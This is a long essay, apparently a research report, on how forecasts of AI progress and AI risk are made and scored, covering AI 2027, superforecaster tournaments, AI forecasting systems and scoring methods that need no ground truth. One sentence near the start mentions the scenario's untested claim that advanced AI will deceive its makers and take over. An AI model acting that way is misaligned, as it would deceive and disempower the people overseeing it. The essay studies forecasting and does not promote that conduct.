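Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, which is impressive given how many experts expected much slower progress. The single figure for pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power before combining them gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figures because they care more about AI's abilities than about the size of its data centres.

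The August grading was also uncertain because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began. This change made progress since then look slower relative to the scenario. In August they judged the speed-up to be behind the scenario's schedule, but their later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* put it about five months ahead.

Kokotajlo also uses the pace to forecast. If the scenario places an event 24 months after its start, a pace of 75% implies that it will happen after 32 months. On this basis, Lifland and colleagues put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. The method assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same order, only slower or faster. So far, events have tested the claims about better coding tools and rising revenue, but not whether advanced AI will deceive its makers and take over, which people disagree about most. The authors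 also graded the scenario themselves, and admit that some of its claims about AI training were already true when they published it.

### Sets without a single storyline

Governments and international bodies usually publish several scenarios without choosing one. A working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sets out four, ranging from stalled to accelerated AI progress, and treats them all as plausible (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*). The newer British set has five, with names such as "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off", grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or sharply accelerated by 2030.

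A set like this does not mislead readers about the date, and a department can use it without first settling an argument about superintelligence. But if the scenarios cover almost everything that could happen, few outcomes could prove the set wrong. AI has improved a great deal since the OECD paper came out in February 2026, so progress did not stall at that month's level, though it could still stall before 2030. Because the set has no probabilities, readers can't tell how much less likely the stalled scenario has become.

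### Role-play

Scenario writers tend to decide what every character does, so their governments and companies may behave more sensibly or foolishly than real ones would. In a role-play exercise, different people make those decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises for *AI 2027*. In Intelligence Rising, a game designed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and others, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, choosing what to develop and whether to cooperate.

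In 2024 the game's organisers reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. Races between the players were often destabilising, and international agreements were common but hard to keep. These patterns may reflect how people behave under pressure, but they also depend on the rules. If the designers make rapid progress possible and rewarding, players will probably race.

Some experimental evidence suggests that role-play can improve forecasts. In 2002 Kesten Green gave disguised descriptions of six real conflicts to people who did not know how they had ended. Those who simply predicted the outcome were right 28% of the time, and experts in game theory were right 37% of the time. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Green's players were imitating people with familiar motives, and a game in which someone plays a superintelligent AI is far from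 anything he tested.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Working through scenarios can make forecasts worse. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts imagine many ways in which Canada's or Japan's future might unfold. Afterwards, they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The experts who drew on many ideas had been the better forecasters, but they were affected the most, apparently because they could find something believable in nearly every story.

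Other experiments found that scenarios can help with decisions. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single scenario made transport experts keener on investments that would be useful in it, while several scenarios made them favour flexible investments. The scenarios did not consistently change the experts' confidence. In a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others randomly assigned some forecasters to scenario training and others to probability training. Probability training improved accuracy more. However, the tournament's questions were settled within about a year, so the result may not apply to the long-range problems that scenarios are mainly for.

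In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would first write several scenarios, then look for near-term events that are more likely in some than in others. Forecasters would give probabilities for those events, and their scores would show whom to listen to. The scenarios would help planners choose questions that matter, and the answers would indicate which future was becoming more likely.

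The labour ministry could try this with its forecasts of AI progress. Suppose it thinks that AI will pass a certain test by the end of 2027 with a probability of 80% if progress stays fast and 30% if it slows. If $w$ is the probability of fast progress, the overall chance of passing is:

$$0.8w + 0.3(1-w)$$

If good forecasters give a 70% chance of passing, $w$ must be 80%, so the ministry learns something before the test. If the ministry had started with $w$ at 60%, it might now put more of its budget into the reserve fund. But the 80% and 30% chances of passing are themselves guesses, and a single result can't show whether they were right.

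The proposal works best when scenarios differ early. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge only when the committee votes, so forecasts of benchmark results or revenue before then could not show which ending is coming. Questions about how companies respond to smaller warning signs might help more, if planners can agree beforehand on what counts as a good response.

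## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run judgement to trust

Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal assumes that people who forecast the next year or two well deserve more trust about later decades. Many people apply the same idea to AI risk. Superforecasters have excellent records on short-run questions, and in 2022 they put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 well below 1%, so perhaps everyone else should do the same. The argument has three premises:

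1. Accuracy on short-run questions is a lasting skill, not luck.
2. People with this skill keep their advantage when the horizon grows from months to decades.
3. They also keep it in fields that change quickly or have no close precedent.

### Skill and longer horizons

There is good evidence that accuracy is a lasting skill, most of it from the US intelligence agencies' tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won the tournament with thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together the next year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next.

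If accuracy were pure luck, that correlation would be about zero. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A correlation of 0.65 implies that a year later they will still average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of roughly 94% of forecasters. Some of the superforecasters' later success may have come from their new teammates, since teams in the project did better than individuals, but that can't explain the whole pattern.

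Nobody has properly tested whether forecasters who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over decades. Most of the project's questions were settled within a year, and Tetlock's 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders came from people he had not selected for short-run accuracy.

A habit that works in the short run can also fail in the long run. Suppose a kind of government has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and a forecaster says 5% whatever period the question covers. That is the best possible answer for one year. Over 25 years, the chance of collapse is $1-0.95^{25}$, or 72%, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%. Many forecasters in Tetlock's 25-year study made a milder version of this mistake.

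### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, partly to learn whether people who forecast the short run accurately tend to hold any particular view of long-run risks. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

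The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy on questions with earlier dates and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody could check answers for dates after 2030 soon enough to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

The median forecasts below are from Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last row comes from a follow-up survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as much as such AI would.

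| AI risk | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The two groups largely agreed where there was plenty of past data, for example on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the groups' largest disagreement about risk was over AI, and few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

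In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

Participants had simpler explanations too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

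The 3% figure may also not represent AI experts in general. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that community. Still, the median in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers was higher, at 5%, for a somewhat broader outcome.

### What the first scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups among them was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

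The experts did better on AI, however. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
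| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected slower change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate than experts on AI and more accurate on climate technology. If so, the two groups' equal overall scores partly reflect the mix of questions.

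Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. So a forecaster could score well by expecting things to continue as before, which is the assumption in dispute when people argue about advanced AI.

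The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so in this sample the most accurate forecasters gave no clear support to either side.

### How little 38 questions can prove

These results don't show that short-run accuracy and long-run judgement are unrelated. With 169 people, researchers can't distinguish a correlation smaller than about 0.15 from zero. Scores on a few dozen questions also depend a lot on luck. If luck caused three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, it would halve any correlation with them, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

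Related questions make the problem worse. If the results of $n$ questions have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, they provide about as much information as this many independent questions:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 38 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about eight.

The four AI outcomes are probably much more closely related than that. If they were independent, we could multiply each group's four probabilities together, and the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts. But if all four depended on a single fact, such as how quickly language models would improve, they would be closer to one result that favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

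Even a much longer list might not settle the argument about extinction. Karger and colleagues found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides expect the same thing, the outcome can't show which of them is right. The last row of the tournament table suggests that agreeing on when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle the argument either. If both groups in the tournament became certain that it would arrive by 2070, the experts would still see six times as much risk, so much of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

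Some questions that settle in 2030 may be more useful. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

Good forecasters outside the tournament don't all share the superforecasters' view either. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that Metaculus and the Samotsvety group, which had both done very well in Scott Alexander's annual forecasting contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that members of these groups influence one another. Alexander lowered his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% because of the tournament. He says McCluskey's account was the main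 reason he didn't lower it further.

### A panel that keeps forecasting AI

Scoring people repeatedly on AI itself would be more informative. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is doing this over three years, with monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its early results, Tetlock and Karger attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement among the experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

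The panel's forecast for at least one test soon proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. But that was only five of 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them. The institute plans to find out who was most accurate on such questions and what they believe about other topics.

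In spring 2026 the panel revised its views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the expected score for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters now expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050 for experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

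These AGI dates need careful reading because they estimate when more than half of the panel's own members would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median member of each group gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. The definition of AGI was also demanding, since the system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a limited cost.

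The superforecasters deserve credit for revising their forecasts as the evidence changed, but the revisions make it harder to cite "the superforecasters' view" of AI risk. The 0.38% figure comes from 2022, before ChatGPT, and forecasters who now expect faster progress might give a different answer. However, when the institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, most did not change their estimates.

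### What forecasters got wrong and right by October 2026

Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. However, this result depends on which of the leaders' many predictions one counts.

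Todd was too cautious himself. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the best score had reached 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

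A forecast of extinction from AI depends on how capable AI becomes and on what it does to the world. Superforecasters' cautious forecasts have done badly on AI's capabilities but well, so far, on its effects. Someone who trusts their low estimate of extinction risk can cite AI's small effect on the economy, but a large effect could still come later, once AI is much more capable.

### Why they underestimated AI

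Many forecasters seem to have relied on base rates from slower times. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters in the tournament saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. Their forecasts of spending fit this account. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34–91%. Over eight years, spending would grow 2.3-fold at 11% a year and about tenfold at 34%. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million and that rapid growth could not last.

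Todd blames two other mistakes for the errors in his early forecasts. After progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread benchmark curves. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial.

Forecasting scores on FrontierMath required the right starting point as well as the right curve. Epoch AI gives a starting score of 2% and a best score of about 41% for the end of 2025. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given about 70% by September 2026. Because a score can't exceed 100%, it makes more sense to assume that the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor each month. That gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% almost at once, and both methods give about 55%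 when they start from there.

The errors might also have been bad luck, with one surprise about the pace of progress making many related forecasts wrong at once. This probably explains part of the superforecasters' poor scores, but not why forecasters underestimated benchmarks in the earlier Metaculus tournament, in 2022 and again in 2025, when they had previous errors to learn from. People who followed AI closely could do better. In Epoch AI's exercise, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, although the same group's forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low.

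The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to doubt the third premise. Their general skill did not make up for knowing less about the field, at least in 2022. By 2026 their expectations had largely caught up with the experts'. This suggests that the skill may help people learn about a new field but not keep them from being wrong about it at first.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions and sometimes beat them. These systems usually combine one or more language models with software that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and averages several answers. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others automatically from data such as share prices.

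In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Earlier that year, the median superforecaster on LEAP had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert had expected it by 2030.

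Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison between AI systems and human superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters who made them worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

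Good Judgment also suspects the systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the current price for market questions, and the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably improved on the prices, after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would seem to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The superforecasters' median came close but did not pass either, so copying is a problem for using these questions to compare people as well as machines.

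Good Judgment cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of US interest rate decisions as a better test. In that comparison, an AI system only matched the market. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. But for a single event that happens, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 over a forecast of 92%.

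Metaculus avoids the outdated comparison by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. The best individuals still have an edge, since four of the professionals finished ahead of every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the site's open summer contest. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best people.

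The argument for trusting superforecasters about the long run could also be made for AI systems. They can answer thousands of questions, which makes it easier to show that their accuracy isn't luck. But companies replace their models every few months, and one version's record may not hold for the next. Their record also extends no further ahead than the superforecasters' does, since Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the settled questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. AI systems may also share people's blind spots about AI, because they learn largely from what people have written.

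Agreement among several AI systems would not add much either. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches. The best model did as well as the bookmakers, but the models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. Some of that agreement is expected, because everyone can see which team is stronger. Even so, seven models with the same low estimate of extinction risk should count for much less than seven independent judgements.

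AI offers one way to test long-range forecasting without waiting for the outcomes. A model trained only on texts written before 1990 could forecast the next thirty years, and researchers could score its forecasts the same day. Today's models can't be tested this way because they were trained on text about those years. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on questions with known answers, because information about the outcome often leaks into the test. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites experiments in which models given such instructions still did not forecast like models that had never seen the later information.

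## Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

A good record on short-run questions is only indirect evidence about a forecast for 2100, so researchers have looked for other things to score now. They check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, compare them with those of other skilled people, look for events that would come sooner and bear on the final question, or test forecasts against reruns of past events.

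### Consistency

Probabilities have to obey certain rules however the future turns out. For example, the chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if people break these rules and will bet at their own stated odds, a bookmaker can choose bets that leave them with a loss whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

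Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will do most programming by 2030, a 50% chance that it will do most AI research by 2035 if that happens, and a 20% chance of both. Each number looks reasonable, but 60% of 50% is 30%, not 20%. At the forecaster's own prices, the bookmaker can propose three deals:

- The forecaster sells, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen.
- The forecaster buys, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AI does most research, with a refund if it doesn't do most programming.
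- The forecaster buys, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays 50 cents if AI does most programming.

| Outcome (amounts in cents) | Ticket on both | Ticket on research | Ticket on programming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and research | 20 − 100 | −50 + 100 | −30 + 50 | −10 |
| Programming only | 20 | −50 | −30 + 50 | −10 |
| No programming milestone | 20 | −50 + 50 | −30 | −10 |

The forecaster loses 10 cents in every case, and nobody has to wait until 2035 to find that out.

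Language models often give probabilities that contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two combined. A bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked on those answers. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for the least consistent.

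Even GPT-OSS-120B became much less consistent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." The inconsistency almost disappeared when the model was given all 14 questions about a stock at once, so it could evidently make its answers fit together when it had the related questions in front of it. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, and could measure the inconsistency of those answers immediately.

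Measuring consistency would be more useful if it also indicated accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten consistency rules and two sets of questions, one from forecasting sites and one written from news articles. The table shows how strongly violations of some of the rules correlated with worse Brier scores across models.

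| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well a model followed the rule that the imaginary forecaster broke was among the best predictors of its accuracy. But the study covered few models, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer match between models' rankings for consistency and for accuracy, although some of their models had training data that ran past the dates in question, which may have made those models more accurate.

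Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that settle by 2028, so that people can compare forecasters now. A forecaster could prepare for such checks without learning anything about the world. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the test on opposites, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. They fail the test on conditional probabilities, because if one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both should be 25%. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the model did better on that rule but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

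A consistent forecaster can still be absurdly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both have consistent beliefs. Consistency checks are a good way to catch careless mistakes, but they can't settle a disagreement between two careful people.

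### Paying people to agree

Another approach is to pay forecasters for matching other forecasters' answers. The organisers can pay immediately, so forecasters have an incentive to answer carefully even when the question is about extinction.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to be well informed and to work hard, your best guess at its median should be close to your best guess at the truth.

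The method can fail if people expect others to be lazy. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. If each expects the others to write "zero" without doing any research, zero is the best answer for all of them. Karger and colleagues argue that a single participant whom everyone knows to be diligent can prevent this, provided people who do the research expect to reach the same answer.

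They tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. One group could win $100 for accuracy, a second could win $100 for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On another measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first but still beat the control group.

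This result is encouraging, but the study did not test two groups predicting each other. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom the organisers had scored against real outcomes. The participants may have treated those answers as a close substitute for the truth. No group has a track record that would justify doing the same with forecasts of extinction.

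In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimate American deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. Each team tried to predict the other's estimates. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the best single policy.

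The forecasts of total deaths were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was also near 280,000, a participant who correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned more by forecasting a lower number.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

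Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a score that gives people with unpopular opinions a reason to state them. In the method of Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer $k$ scores:

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

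Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction of the share who chose $j$. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero if the person predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise.

*“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) uses the example of a survey question on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Of those who answered, 67% said yes, but the group had predicted that 77% would. The first term of the score is therefore $\ln(0.67/0.77)$, or −0.14, for people who said yes and $\ln(0.33/0.23)$, or 0.36, for people who said no. Someone who made the same prediction as the group loses 0.03 whichever answer they gave. The people who said no get the higher score, and they are right,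 because the capital is Harrisburg.

The method works here because people who know the answer is Harrisburg can guess that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia are less likely to suspect that a third of the group will say Harrisburg. Prelec proved that honest answers score highest when everyone else is honest too, assuming a very large group whose members started with the same beliefs and care only about their scores.

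He also proved that the scores rank people by how much probability they gave to the true answer, but only if the group's opinions contain enough information to establish that answer. This assumption is reasonable for state capitals but doubtful for the long-run effects of AI. Suppose 30% of AI researchers say that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, when the group predicted that only 20% would. Those researchers gain $\ln(0.3/0.2)$, or 0.41, from the first term. They may know something the others don't, or they may just have kept their worries to themselves.

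### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money when an event turns out as they expected. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out without an event. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns an amount that depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one. If a forecaster changes the probability from $q_0$ to $q$, and the final forecast is $r$, the payment is proportional to:

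$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

A forecaster who raises the probability from 10% to 20% gains 0.08 if the market closes at 25% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 5%. The designers treat the final forecast as a substitute for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's. Without the flat fee, someone who forecasts just before the end could profit by misleading the last person. If everyone repeats the same number, they all earn nothing because nobody has improved on anyone else's forecast.

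Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, which means nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and then receives separate evidence that is independent given the true answer. People who forecast the effects of AI tend to start from different theories and read the same research, so both assumptions are doubtful. The designers named experimental tests as the most important next step.

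Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that nobody should recommend them for practical use yet, because the evidence is sparse and weak. Many are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay. Some results are promising, though. In one study Lehmann describes, scoring people against the combined forecast of others improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

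### Why a shared error goes unpunished

Reciprocal scoring, Prelec's method and self-resolving markets all compare people's answers only with other people's answers, so a mistake that everyone makes lowers nobody's score. In late 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems by about 2054. Reciprocal scoring would have given a researcher who said 2026 one of the worst scores, and the organisers would have paid the prizes long before the proofs appeared.

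The last person to forecast in a self-resolving market has seen more forecasts than anyone else, but if the earlier forecasters all relied on the same bad assumption, the last one will probably rely on it too.

The choice of which group to match can also determine the answer. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave extinction from AI a much lower probability than AI experts did. Participants paid to match either group would have had a reason to move their forecasts toward that group's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend reciprocal scoring for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that even a modest improvement in judgement could save a great many lives. The method may well make people work harder, but it can't show which group they should match.

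### Looking for early signs

Some events before 2030 might show which side is right about 2100. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's view on a larger question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the best cruxes that would be resolved by 2030.

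The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median for the 11 concerned participants, all experts in the field, was 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Part of that small change came from events outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

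To compare cruxes, the institute measured their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty about the larger question. One way to measure uncertainty about an event with probability $p$ is:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. If the crux has a probability $c$ of coming true, and the forecaster would then move to $p_1$ or otherwise to $p_0$, its value is:

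$$H(p) - \left[c\,H(p_1) + (1-c)\,H(p_0)\right]$$

In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the risk rises to 29.7%. The participant's uncertainty is 0.562 now and would be 0.232 or 0.608 afterwards, an average of 0.533 when weighted by probability. The crux is worth the difference, 0.029. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562, so the crux provides about 5% of that.

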